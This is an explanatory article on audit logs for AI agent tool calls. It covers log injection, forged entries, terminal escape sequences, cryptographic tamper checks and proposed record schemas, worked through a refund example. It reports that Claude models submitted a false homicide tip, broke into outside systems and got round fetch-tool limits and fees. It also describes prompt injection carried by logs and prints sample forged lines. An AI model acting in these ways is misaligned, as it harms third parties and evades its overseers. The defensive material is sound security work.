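# Audit logs for AI tool calls: forged entries, tampering and non-repudiation

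## What a tool-call log records and how it can fail

An audit log is a chronological record of actions in a computer system that lets someone establish later who did what, and when. Banks and hospitals have kept such logs for decades. More recently, audit logs have also been used for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A tool call is the model's request, with named arguments, for software outside the model to perform an action such as sending an email, changing a database row or refunding an order. The program that runs the agent, called the harness, passes messages to the model, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for tools on separate servers.

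When somebody disputes an action, the log is often the only evidence. An investigator can question a human clerk about a refund, but questioning a model is less useful because it retains nothing of the session. Unless the harness supplies the old record, the model may well generate a plausible but made-up account.

### A refund for order 1042

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that the goods in order 1042 arrived broken, and wants the 40 euros back. The agent makes the refund. Some weeks later there is a dispute. Perhaps the customer says that no money came, or the shop's accountant says that nobody authorised the payment. The refund went through these steps:

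1. The harness adds the customer's message to the conversation and sends it to the model provider, along with a list of the available tools and their arguments.
2. The model outputs a tool call: `refund`, with order 1042 and an amount of 40 euros. No money has moved yet. So far this is only text.
3. The harness parses the text and applies the operator's rules, for example that a human must approve anything above 100 euros. It then sends the call on as an MCP request. In larger companies the request often passes through a gateway, a proxy that checks and forwards traffic between agents and tools.
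4. The MCP server unpacks the arguments and calls the payment system, using the shop's credentials and not the customer's.
5. The payment system moves the money, books the payment in its own ledger and returns a status with a transaction number.
6. The result travels back to the harness, which appends it to the conversation, and the model generates a reply to the customer.

Several components along this route could write a log, and each has a different part of the story within reach.

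| Component | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The conversation, the tool call, any approval, the result that came back | What the MCP server did between request and result |
| Gateway | The request and the result as they crossed the network | The conversation behind the call, and any call that takes another route |
| MCP server | The arguments it received and its own call to the payment system | What the customer asked for |
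| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections | Usually the meaning: an encrypted connection to a payment host, without order or amount |
| Model provider | The text that went into the model and the text that came out | Whether the harness ever executed the call |

The payment system's ledger is a sixth record. It is the best of the six for checking whether 40 euros moved, but it doesn't record why the money moved.

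A tool-call log is weaker evidence than it looks because the harness is usually the only writer, and where there are several, the same administrator may well control them all. In *Otto Support*, a series on MCP servers by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, Derek Rush points out that MCP defines how a client invokes a tool and how the result comes back, but leaves logging entirely to whoever builds the server. Rush says most servers log either nothing or only a tool name and a time.

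### What one entry contains

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP's *Lack of Audit and Telemetry*, entry MCP08 in its list for MCP, names seven essential fields for a log of agent actions. Filled in for the refund, they give something like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:03:27Z",
  "agent_id": "support-1",
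  "session_id": "7f3a",
  "user_identity": "customer-588",
  "tool_invoked": "refund",
  "parameters_used": {"order_id": 1042, "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"},
  "response_summary": "ok, transaction 90417"
}
```

The values in this entry come from different places. The time comes from the clock of the machine that runs the harness, the customer's identity from the shop's login system, and the order number and amount from the model's output. The "ok" comes from the MCP server. If a bug made that server return "ok" without contacting the payment system, the entry would look the same. The entry is therefore direct evidence that the harness received this call and this answer, but only indirect evidence that anybody got 40 euros.

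The list also has no field for an approval. For an accountant who says that nobody authorised the refund, this entry settles nothing.

If a harness writes a single entry for each tool call, after the result arrives, the log will have no record of a refund that went through just before a crash. Bishop Fox's demonstration server avoids this by writing two entries, one for the call and one for the result.

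### Debugging logs and audit logs

Programmers mostly write logs for themselves. A debugging log helps an operator find out why something broke, and that operator has no reason to deceive anybody. An audit log has to be credible to someone who does not trust its writer, such as the customer in the refund dispute, a regulator or a court.

Bishop Fox's practice server for security training writes a minimal log and a full log of the same events. In its example attack, an agent uses a web-fetching tool to read an internal address that returns a temporary administrator token. The minimal log records this in one line with the time, the tool's name, a session number and "ok". A harmless fetch of a documentation page would produce the same line. The full log records details an investigator could use, including the complete address, a flag for an internal destination, the size of the response (124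 bytes) and a hash of its content.

Even the full log has gaps. One tool takes no arguments, so its entries record only that someone used it. Another writes temporary passwords to a plain text file outside the logging system.

Bishop Fox calls the fuller file the audit log, which is a fair name because of its detail. The same server writes both files to the same folder, so anyone who controls that server can edit either one. Adding fields therefore doesn't make the log more trustworthy. Rush recommends sending logs elsewhere before a malicious server can delete them.

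An audit log can also be accurate and still be of little use. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use a crafted email or document to make the assistant send out company data without a click from the user. Bishop Fox reports that the theft looked like routine Copilot activity in the standard Microsoft 365 audit logs.

### How OWASP states the problem

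MCP08 is mainly about missing or poor logging. OWASP warns that without adequate logs, organisations cannot see what their agents do, what data they access or how they reach decisions, and an agent could leak data for weeks before anyone noticed. The entry describes four attack scenarios: a compromised healthcare agent exports patient records in small amounts, a developer switches off telemetry for a "testing session" and extracts pricing data, a malicious PDF leads an agent to send out credentials, and a compliance bot gradually starts approving violations. In all four, the relevant records are missing rather than false, but OWASP's advice also covers tampering. It recommends write-once storage, two people's consent for any deletion, and drills in which staff try to tamper with the log to see whether an alarm goes off.

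The absence is apparently common. Bishop Fox cites a 2026 industry survey of 919 organisations in which 24.4% reported full visibility into their agents' interactions, while 88% had confirmed or suspected a security incident involving agents. Both figures are self-reported, and "confirmed or suspected" could cover a wide range of cases. The visibility figure is more credible because companies have little reason to understate how well they monitor their own systems.

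OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, comes closer to the refund dispute. Its threat T8, "Repudiation and Untraceability", arises when nobody can trace an agent's actions or account for them, because of insufficient logging or opaque decision-making. In one scenario, an attacker exploits weaknesses in a financial system's logging so that unauthorised transactions leave an incomplete record or none. In another, an attacker triggers a security agent's actions in ways that leave little trace. The last scenario involves no attacker: a regulated firm's logging fails so systematically that the firm cannot show whether it followed the rules.

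T8's name combines two problems that should be treated separately. Untraceability means that nobody can find out what happened, while repudiation means that a party denies an action and the others cannot prove it. All three scenarios are essentially about untraceability. A shop with a complete log in its own database has solved untraceability but still faces repudiation, because the customer can reply that the shop wrote the log itself.

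### A false tip in Philadelphia

An agent's actions can go unnoticed for some time, as a report by the AI company Anthropic showed in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour by Claude models during tests and internal work: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a token or a fee to reach data, and using URL shorteners to get past limits in a fetch tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

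One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

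That was on 18 July. According to the police account in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Auditors want this kind of evidence, recorded by a party that the agent's operator did not control. But the record was no help for eleven weeks, because an anonymous tip in a spam folder gave the police no reason to suspect a language model. They could connect it to Claude only after Anthropic notified them.

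Records on the operator's side can also go unread. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes separate cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of the models' sessions. The scan missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unrecognised for some seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing further of similar severity.

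### Ways for the record to go wrong

Unread logs are one problem among several. The entry for order 1042 could mislead, or fail to help, in at least these ways:

- The customer types text into the complaint that makes the harness write an additional, invented entry. In a plain-text log a line break in the right place can be enough. This is log injection.
- The complaint contains an instruction aimed at a language model that will later summarise the log, such as an order to leave out refunds. The model follows it. This is prompt injection, with the log as the carrier.
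- Someone with access to the storage changes 40 to 400 afterwards, or deletes the entry. This is log tampering.
- The refund never reaches the log, because a script called the payment system directly or because the harness crashed. Every entry that does exist is accurate.
- Nobody disputes the entry's content, but they disagree about who was behind it. The shop blames the customer's session, the customer blames the agent, and the harness vendor suspects a stolen key.
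- An attacker, or just an agent stuck in a loop, produces a million entries. The refund falls out of storage, or no reviewer ever gets to it.
- The log is correct and complete, and an intruder reads it to collect customer data, access tokens and the names of internal servers for a later attack.

These failures require very different levels of access. Anyone who can message the support agent can try to forge an entry or plant an instruction, while changing a stored entry takes write access. Entries may also be omitted without anyone intending it. A defence against a dishonest administrator can therefore be useless against a dishonest customer, and vice versa.

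### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Most of the technical defences use three cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. If the customer noted the hash of the refund entry in November, a change from 40 to 400 will show up in March. An extra space also changes the hash, so the parties need a canonical serialization, a rule that gives each record exactly one byte sequence. Hashing requires no secret, so anyone who alters the entry can compute a new hash for it. The check therefore works only if the old hash was kept where the forger could not change it. Anyone can also recover an input that is easy to guess, for example by hashing every amount from 1 to 1,000 euros and comparing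 the results. The response hash in Bishop Fox's sample entry has been cut to 64 bits, so someone who chooses both inputs could find two with the same hash after about 2³² attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in an afternoon. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, which extends the check from single entries to their order.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. The writer computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*, and stores it with the entry. The checker, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares. The usual construction, HMAC, hashes twice:

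HMAC(*k*, *m*) = H((*k* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*k* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here H is the hash function, *k* is the key padded to a fixed length, opad and ipad are public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. An intruder who can edit the log but lacks the key cannot produce a valid tag for a changed entry. However, checking a tag takes the same key as making one, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the shop and its auditor both hold the key, the auditor can be confident that an entry came from the shop, but a judge cannot tell which of the two wrote it.

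A digital signature removes that symmetry by using a pair of keys. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) with a private key *sk*, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) with the matching public key *pk*. A customer, a regulator and a court can therefore all verify the same entry without being able to forge one. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show who used the key or whether the 40 euros arrived.

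OWASP's advice blurs these differences. MCP08 recommends "cryptographic hashing (HMAC, SHA-256)" for log files, as though the two were interchangeable, but anyone who can edit both the log and a plain SHA-256 hash stored beside it can change the log and recompute the hash. T8 goes further by recommending logs that are "cryptographically signed and immutable", which is closer to what a dispute between strangers requires. However, all of these methods only protect data that the log writer has already accepted, so a harness that signs every entry will also sign a fake one that arrived in a customer's complaint.

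## Log injection: forged entries through unsanitised input

Log injection works without access to the log file, because the legitimate log writer copies the attacker's text into the record in a form that readers mistake for a genuine entry.

The standard definition of log injection is *CWE-117* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. It covers programs that build log messages from external input without correctly neutralising the special elements in it. MITRE also lists the term "log forging" for cases in which an attacker adds entries or changes how software parses an existing one. Forged entries can hide an attacker's tracks, implicate somebody else, or break the log file's format so that automatic processing fails.

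### A complaint with a line break

Suppose the `refund` tool also takes a free-text note, and the harness writes a plain-text log with this Python statement:

```python
log.info(f"refund requested order={order_id} amount={amount} note={note}")
```

The logging library adds the time and the severity level in front. The customer types a complaint of two lines:

```text
Goods arrived broken
2026-11-12 14:03:28 INFO refund approved by supervisor order=1042
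```

The model copies the complaint into the `note` argument. Inside the tool call, which is JSON, the line break is just the two characters `\n`. The harness's parser turns them back into a real line break before the logging statement runs, and the file ends up like this:

```text
2026-11-12 14:03:27 INFO refund requested order=1042 amount=40 note=Goods arrived broken
2026-11-12 14:03:28 INFO refund approved by supervisor order=1042
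```

The harness logged one event, but the file has two entries. The accountant who complained that nobody authorised the payment can now find an apparent approval in the log. The second entry moved no money and changed no permission, so it affects only the people or programs that read the log later.

To forge a convincing line, the customer has to know the approximate time and the log's format, which is public if the harness is open source. Text that the logging statement adds after the note, such as ` session=7f3a`, is a harder problem because it would end up on the forged line. The sample attack in GitHub's *Log injection*, a help page for the code analyser CodeQL, ends with a second line break, which moves any such text onto its own line. A stray fragment like that is a reason to check whether the line above it was forged.

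### Characters that forge or hide entries

Which characters are dangerous depends on the program that displays or parses the log.

| Character | Notation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line feed | `\n`, or `%0A` in a web address | Starts a new entry in any log with one entry per line |
| Carriage return | `\r`, or `%0D` | Ends a line in some programs; in a terminal, moves the cursor back so that later text overwrites earlier text |
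| Unicode line breaks | U+0085, U+2028, U+2029 | Start a new line in some programs and not in others |
| Escape | `\x1b` | Begins a command to the terminal |
| Angle bracket | `<` | Begins a tag if a web page displays the log |

Tools handle the three Unicode characters differently. Python's `splitlines()` function splits a string at all of them, but reading a file line by line does not by default. Two auditors using different scripts could therefore count different numbers of entries in the same log.

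Terminal escape sequences are more dangerous than injected line feeds because they can hide genuine entries as well as add false ones. The sequence `\x1b[2J` clears the screen, and `\x1b[31m` turns the following text red. An attacker can clear the operator's screen, move the cursor to the top and print a few invented lines, all without a line feed. The original entries are still in the file, but an operator who runs plain `cat` sees the invented lines in their place. A viewer that prints control characters visibly, such as `cat -v`, shows the injected sequences.

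Attackers can also inject HTML into logs that are read in a web-based viewer. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Apache Karaf, a platform for running Java applications. Karaf's default configuration printed log messages without escaping them, so attackers could insert line breaks to forge entries, or HTML tags to run scripts in the browser of anyone who opened the log. *Three Secure Coding Lessons from A Log Injection Bug in Django* (2026) recounts Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Java library Log4j, in which the logging software itself interpreted and executed text from attackers.

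### Where untrusted text enters a tool-call log

A conventional web application receives most of its untrusted text in requests. An agent has more openings, and some of them look internal:

- **Arguments.** The model fills these in, often with words from a customer, an email or a web page.
- **Tool names.** If a model outputs a call to a tool that does not exist, the harness may well log the unknown name.
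- **Web addresses and headers.** IBM's *Coverage for mcpgateway / utils / log_sanitizer.py* (2026) contains the source code of a cleaning function for an MCP gateway. Its comments give the example of a login address with an encoded line break, which produces an invented log line with the level CRITICAL.
- **Tool results.** Whoever runs the remote service chooses the text of its answers.
- **Error messages.** These usually repeat the input that caused the error. According to *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI debugging agents, any regular user who can trigger an exception can place text in a cloud log this way.
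- **The model's own output.** A reply or a summary can repeat any of the text above.

A line break in the complaint form can also end up in the `note` argument that the model writes. A programmer may reasonably distrust the form and still trust `note`, since it arrives from the model provider and not from the customer, but it is safer to treat every value in a log entry as untrusted.

### The flaw in Red Hat's MCP server

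In April 2026 Red Hat disclosed a log injection vulnerability, CVE-2026-6494, in the MCP server for Ansible Automation Platform (AAP), its software for configuring and managing large numbers of machines. The server groups its tools into six toolsets, and a client selects one in the URL. Red Hat's *Running the MCP server for Ansible Automation Platform as a standalone container* gives the pattern as `/mcp/<toolset>`, for example `/mcp/job_management`.

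According to Red Hat's *Bug 2459131 (CVE-2026-6494)* (2026), the server passed this part of the address, the parameter `toolsetroute`, straight to the JavaScript function `console.log()`. An attacker could replace the toolset's name with line breaks, tabs and escape sequences without logging in. The flaw affected all six toolset endpoints. The log was append-only, so the attacker could not delete anything, but escape sequences could clear earlier entries from view and put convincing forgeries in their place.

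Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6494* describes the likely harm as social engineering, in which an operator reads a made-up error message and then runs a dangerous command or opens a malicious link. This is plausible because Red Hat instructs operators of the standalone version to run `podman logs` when something fails, which prints the log in a terminal. An operator with a broken server is looking for an error message that contains a solution, and may have administrator rights on the machine.

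Red Hat scored the flaw 5.3 out of 10, a medium rating. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists subscores of 3.9 for ease of attack and 1.4 for impact. The impact score assumes a low effect on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. That is fair for a debugging log but too low for a log that serves as evidence, because a forged entry defeats that log's purpose.

Three Red Hat employees found the flaw. On the day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. It is unclear whether a fix exists. The fixed-version field in Red Hat's bug report is blank, and the GCVE record, with data from as late as October 2026, still lists the package as affected. The record lists only the technology-preview package, which Red Hat supplies for version 2.6 of the platform, and not the separate package for version 2.7.

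This kind of mistake also occurs outside agent software. Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, had nearly the same flaw in 2025: it wrote the path of a web request into its log with control characters intact. OSV's *CVE-2025-48432* (2025) gives it the same 5.3 score. Django rated the severity "low", reasoning that the danger arises only when other tools display or process the log. Audit logs are normally read by other people, so they will usually meet that condition.

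### Rejecting, stripping and encoding

The three main ways to prevent log injection are to reject input that does not match the expected format, to remove dangerous characters, and to encode those characters visibly when writing the entry.

Rejecting input works well where the set of valid values is small. MITRE recommends listing acceptable inputs rather than forbidden ones, since a list of forbidden inputs will probably miss something. Red Hat's server had six valid toolset names, so checking against those six would have caught every forged one. An order number can likewise be limited to digits. A complaint is harder to filter this way, because honest customers also use line breaks, quotation marks and angle brackets.

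Programmers who reject suspicious input must still decide how to log it, since it may be the best evidence of an attack. In the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide *pyscg-0022*, the sample program refuses a username that contains a forged log line, then logs the refusal and the username with the line break shown as a visible `\n`. The guide advises programmers to keep this encoding step even if they validate all input.

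Stripping is the simplest method, and GitHub's JavaScript example uses it: one line of code deletes all line feeds and carriage returns. IBM's function is broader and replaces each control character with a space. For the refund it would produce this:

```text
2026-11-12 14:03:27 INFO refund requested order=1042 amount=40 note=Goods arrived broken 2026-11-12 14:03:28 INFO refund approved by supervisor order=1042
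```

Deleting line breaks from the customer's message removes the false entry, but it also removes evidence. An investigator can no longer see that the customer put a line break exactly where a new entry would begin, which is the best sign that this was an attack and not a clumsy paste. If the customer kept a hash of the original message, the logged version will not match it. Deleting characters can also change the meaning of honest text. If a customer listed two damaged items, 10 and 42, on separate lines, the log would show 1042.

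GitHub's example function leaves escape characters in place, so a terminal attack like the one on Red Hat's server would still work. IBM's pattern covers escape characters but not the Unicode separators U+2028 and U+2029.

Encoding avoids most of these losses. The writer replaces a line break with the visible characters `\n` and an escape character with `\x1b`:

```text
2026-11-12 14:03:27 INFO refund requested order=1042 amount=40 note="Goods arrived broken\n2026-11-12 14:03:28 INFO refund approved by supervisor order=1042"
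```

The result is a single entry in which the attack is plainly visible. The logging code also has to encode each backslash as `\\`. Otherwise nobody can tell a real line break from a backslash and an n that a customer typed. With that rule, an investigator can recover the original text exactly, which is why encoding is the better default for an audit log. JSON libraries apply much the same rule automatically.

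GitHub's advice differs between languages. Its JavaScript page recommends removing line breaks from plain-text entries, while *Log entries created from user input*, its page for Go, recommends encoding user input. For logs that a web page will display, the JavaScript page recommends HTML-encoding the text before logging it. This protects the browser but ties the stored record to one kind of viewer. An organisation that reads its log in several programs would do better to store the text in one reversible encoding and have each program add its own protection.

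Django chose encoding, but needed two attempts to fix the flaw. Arch Linux's *CVE-2025-48432* (2025) notes that the first fix broke things that had worked before, and that a later release replaced it. OSV lists every 5.2 release before 5.2.3 as affected, including 5.2.2, which contained the first fix.

### Finding the flaw in code

Log injection is easy to overlook in a code review because the faulty line looks ordinary. Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, can search for it systematically, and CodeQL does this by tracking the flow of data. GitHub's *Module LogInjectionQuery* defines remote user input as a source, an argument to a logging function as a sink, and certain cleaning functions as sanitisers. CodeQL reports any path it finds from a source to a sink without a sanitiser. In a web application that puts the complaint directly into `note`, it would follow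 the text from the incoming request through each variable to the logging statement.

The result depends on what the analyser counts as a sanitiser. CodeQL's JavaScript query accepts any call to an HTML sanitiser, but these functions commonly leave line breaks in place. A program that cleans the complaint for a browser and then writes it to a plain-text file could pass the check and still allow forged entries.

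Agents make the data harder to trace because the complaint leaves the program in a request to the model provider and comes back inside a tool call. An analyser that has no description of the provider's library may lose track of it there. GitHub has added descriptions of data flow for two Python modules, `openai` and `agents`. The security company Snyk extended its own analyser in July 2025 to trace data that enters through MCP servers, as Roth announced in *Snyk Code*. OpenSSF's guide lists no log injection check for Bandit, a free scanner for Python code.

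It is hard to say how much log injection static analysis catches. MITRE rates its effectiveness for this weakness as high, but also says that it finds "some instances". GitHub rates its query's precision as medium, so programmers can expect some false alarms. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on code by GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the targeted weaknesses in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection in 73.84%. Those figures cover many kinds of weakness, so CodeQL's rate for log injection alone could be higher or lower.

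Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 language models from seven families write 380,800 small programs in five languages, and ran each program against an attack input. Newer models produced safer code overall, but not for log injection, where nearly all the working programs were vulnerable in every model family and language. The typical Python program wrote the message into the log unchanged, as in `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`. This is worrying because language models now write a lot of the software that does the logging.

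The benchmark's prompts did not mention security, and it covers some weaknesses with only one or two tasks. A model with explicit security instructions might do better. But most programmers probably don't ask for safe logging, so an MCP server that a model wrote from an ordinary prompt should be treated as suspect until someone has tested its logging with input that contains a line break.

Developers seem to report log injection rarely. Yuan and colleagues collected 101 security problems in logging code from 63 open-source projects, and only two were log injection, compared with 36 cases of missing redaction. One possible reason is that a leaked password is visible to anyone who opens the log, while an injectable logging statement causes no trouble until somebody abuses it. Yuan and colleagues also tested whether eight language models could spot the problems. Five recognised both injection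 cases from the code alone, but two cases are far too few to conclude much.

### A lie without special characters

Now suppose the customer leaves out the line break and writes "Your supervisor already approved this refund." The log contains one entry, with a false claim in the note. Neither encoding nor CodeQL helps here. The entry accurately records what the customer wrote, so it isn't forged. Anyone who treats it as an approval has confused what the customer claimed with what the harness observed.

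A harder case uses only ordinary characters and is a forgery all the same:

```text
Goods arrived broken approved_by=supervisor-2
```

The plain-text format above separates fields with spaces and equals signs, so a simple parser will read `approved_by` as a field that the harness wrote. IBM's function would leave this input unchanged because it contains no control characters. It still counts as log forging in MITRE's sense, because the attacker has changed how software parses the entry. Putting the note in quotation marks prevents this, provided the log writer also encodes any quotation marks inside the note.

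A more exact test than any list of characters is whether the log survives a round trip. Let *W* be the function that writes an entry and *R* the one that reads the file back. For all entries *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, whatever text they contain, the following should hold:

*R*(*W*(*e*₁) ‖ … ‖ *W*(*e*ₙ)) = (*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

A log passes the test for injection if the reader gets back the same entries, with the same fields, that the writer received. It fails if a line break in the input splits an entry, or if the input adds an invented `approved_by` field. Stripping characters from the input also fails the test, because the reader doesn't get the original text back. The customer's false statement passes, because the log returns it exactly as it was received.

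A log can preserve its input exactly and still mislead. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a supervisor approved a refund, and the model outputs a tool call with the argument `approved_by: supervisor-2`. The harness may copy that argument into the log as fact. Escaping doesn't prevent this, because the argument contains no characters that need it. The harness has to take the approval field from the system where supervisors approve refunds, and record the model's version separately as a claim.

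## Structured records: what JSON and a fixed schema fix

A structured record keeps each piece of information in its own named field, so a program that reads the log can separate the customer's text from the harness's. JSON, a text format for named values, is a common choice. A schema fixes which fields an entry has and what type of value each one holds.

### How a JSON library defeats the forged line

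In the plain-text log, the customer's line break created a false approval for order 1042. Suppose the harness writes the same event with Python's JSON library:

```python
entry = {"event": "refund requested", "order_id": order_id,
         "amount": amount, "note": note}
log_file.write(json.dumps(entry) + "\n")
```

1. The variable `note` holds the customer's two lines, with a real line feed (the single byte 0A) between them.
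2. The function `json.dumps` is a serializer, which turns the record into text. JSON does not allow a raw line feed inside a string, so the serializer writes two ordinary characters instead, a backslash and an n.
3. The harness adds one real line feed after the closing brace.
4. A reader splits the file at the real line feeds, parses each line, and turns `\n` back into a line feed inside `note`.

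The file gets one line:

```json
{"event": "refund requested", "order_id": 1042, "amount": 40, "note": "Goods arrived broken\n2026-11-12 14:03:28 INFO refund approved by supervisor order=1042"}
```

The customer can't break out of the string with a quotation mark either, because the serializer writes it as `\"` and a backslash as `\\`. The forgery without special characters, `approved_by=supervisor-2`, also stays inside the note. The log therefore passes the round-trip test, because the reader gets back exactly the entry that the writer received.

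Unicode line breaks such as U+2028 remain a problem because JSON allows them in raw form. Python's library escapes them by default but JavaScript's does not, and a script that splits the file with `splitlines()` would cut an entry in two wherever one appears unescaped. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, avoids the ambiguity by making the ordinary line feed the only separator between entries.

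### Where the protection fails

The escaping comes from the serializer, so a programmer who builds JSON by joining strings loses it:

```python
line = '{"event":"refund","order_id":1042,"note":"' + note + '"}'
```

A customer can now write `broken","approved_by":"supervisor-2` and get this entry:

```json
{"event":"refund","order_id":1042,"note":"broken","approved_by":"supervisor-2"}
```

This is valid JSON with an invented field, so a parser will accept it. By including a closing brace and a line break, the customer could add a second entry.

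Duplicate keys cause a subtler problem. Suppose the model outputs the arguments `{"order_id": 1042, "amount": 40, "amount": 400}`. The JSON standard recommends unique names but doesn't specify what a parser should do with repeated ones. Python's parser keeps the last value, 400, while others keep the first or reject the text. If the harness checks and logs the arguments with one parser but forwards the original text to a payment tool that uses another, the log can show 40 euros when the tool paid 400. The harness should parse the model's text once, reject duplicates, and use the resulting object for the approval check, the log and the request.

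Attackers may also get to choose field names. Some harnesses copy the arguments straight into the top level of the entry:

```python
entry = {"tool": "refund", "approved_by": None, **arguments}
```

If the harness merges a tool call's arguments or a remote server's results into the top level of the record, a field named `approved_by` in either would replace the harness's own value, even if the serializer works correctly. The simplest fix is to put everything from the model under `arguments` and everything from the tool under `result`, and to let only the harness write at the top level. The harness should also reject arguments that aren't in the tool's definition.

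Finally, a viewer can undo the escaping. The command `jq -r .note`, a common way to extract a field from JSON, prints the string as raw text, which restores the customer's line break and any terminal commands like those that threatened Red Hat's operators. The stored file is intact, but the reader sees the forgery again unless the viewer encodes the field. Sharif allows export to CSV, a spreadsheet format, for human review, but requires the JSON file to remain the authoritative record.

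The passage on log injection in the security chapter of Sharif's draft doesn't mention escaping. Its remedies are signatures, hash chains, ordered timestamps, size limits and unique numbers, which work against an outsider who inserts whole records but not against a bad record from the legitimate writer. The draft requires validation against the schema, but it also recommends that software preserve unknown fields in the part of the record that describes the action, so an invented `approved_by` field there could survive.

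### Four lists of fields

No binding standard specifies what a tool-call entry must contain. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 at the earliest. But it does not name the records that would settle a particular claim, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Several groups have proposed lists of what to record.

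Two of these lists are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and a draft has no official standing. Sharif's format (version 01, August 2026) is an individual submission. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions. This draft has more support, since an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with "AI Identity Management System" (AIMS).

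In the July 2026 version, Kasselman and colleagues require seven items in every audit event:

- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the authorization decision
- a timestamp and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

Another IETF draft notes that this list leaves the format of the record to implementers.

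Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) make the most detailed proposal in *Agent Flight Recorder*, and they built a working prototype. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules the system checked, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources and environment behind the action, the code versions, and any other agent that delegated the task.

The table compares these lists with the seven fields from OWASP. The AIMS column follows the July text.

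| Information | OWASP | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS | Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier | Identifier and software version | Authenticated identifier | Hashes of the agent's program and tools |
| User | If applicable | No field | If the agent acts for one | No field |
| Arguments | Yes | Hash only | Not required | As proposed and as executed |
| Result | Summary | Outcome and hash | Not required | Returned value, change or error |
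| Approval | No field | Agent's decision, any human override | Authorization decision | Approver, prompt shown and time |
| Link to other records | Session | Session and previous record | Correlation identifier | Event number, delegating agent's event |

All four include the time and the tool. They differ most on the arguments, which a refund dispute is likely to be about.

### Arguments, results and a shared identifier

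If an entry records a refund by the support agent but omits the order number and amount, the refund could have been 40 euros or 4,000. Zhao calls such values "effect-setting arguments" and rightly criticises AIMS for leaving them out of its minimum fields. An authorization decision is also hard to check without them, since the shop's rule depends on whether the amount is above 100 euros.

Sharif prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log for privacy reasons and stores a hash of the arguments instead. Anyone who needs the originals has to keep them in a separate system. The hash can confirm that a copy of the arguments matches the original, but nobody can read the arguments from the hash if the other system loses them. In the draft's own example, an agent transfers 500 pounds, but the entry for the payment contains neither the amount nor the recipient in readable form. The amount appears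 only as a cost estimate in an earlier entry, and the recipient appears nowhere.

Someone who sees the hash can also guess the arguments and check each guess against it. In the same example, the shortened hash of the payment's arguments matches the SHA-256 hash of the single character `2`, presumably a placeholder. A real order number and amount would take longer to guess, but 10,000 orders and 100,000 possible amounts give only a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes.

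The record needs the result because the call alone shows only what the harness requested. OWASP accepts a summary of the result, which is risky if the model writes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues specify the observable outcome and exclude the agent's interpretation of it. For the refund, that means recording the returned status and the transaction number, which an investigator can look up in the payment system's ledger.

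A correlation identifier is a value that several systems store with their own records of the same action. Suppose order 1042 had two refunds of 40 euros within a minute, and the customer disputes one. Without a shared identifier, an investigator can match the harness's entries to the ledger only by time and amount, which isn't enough to tell these two refunds apart. The harness should generate the identifier and send it with the call, and the payment system has to store it. An IETF draft on audit architecture has three layers, one of which covers this passing of audit context from one participant to the next.

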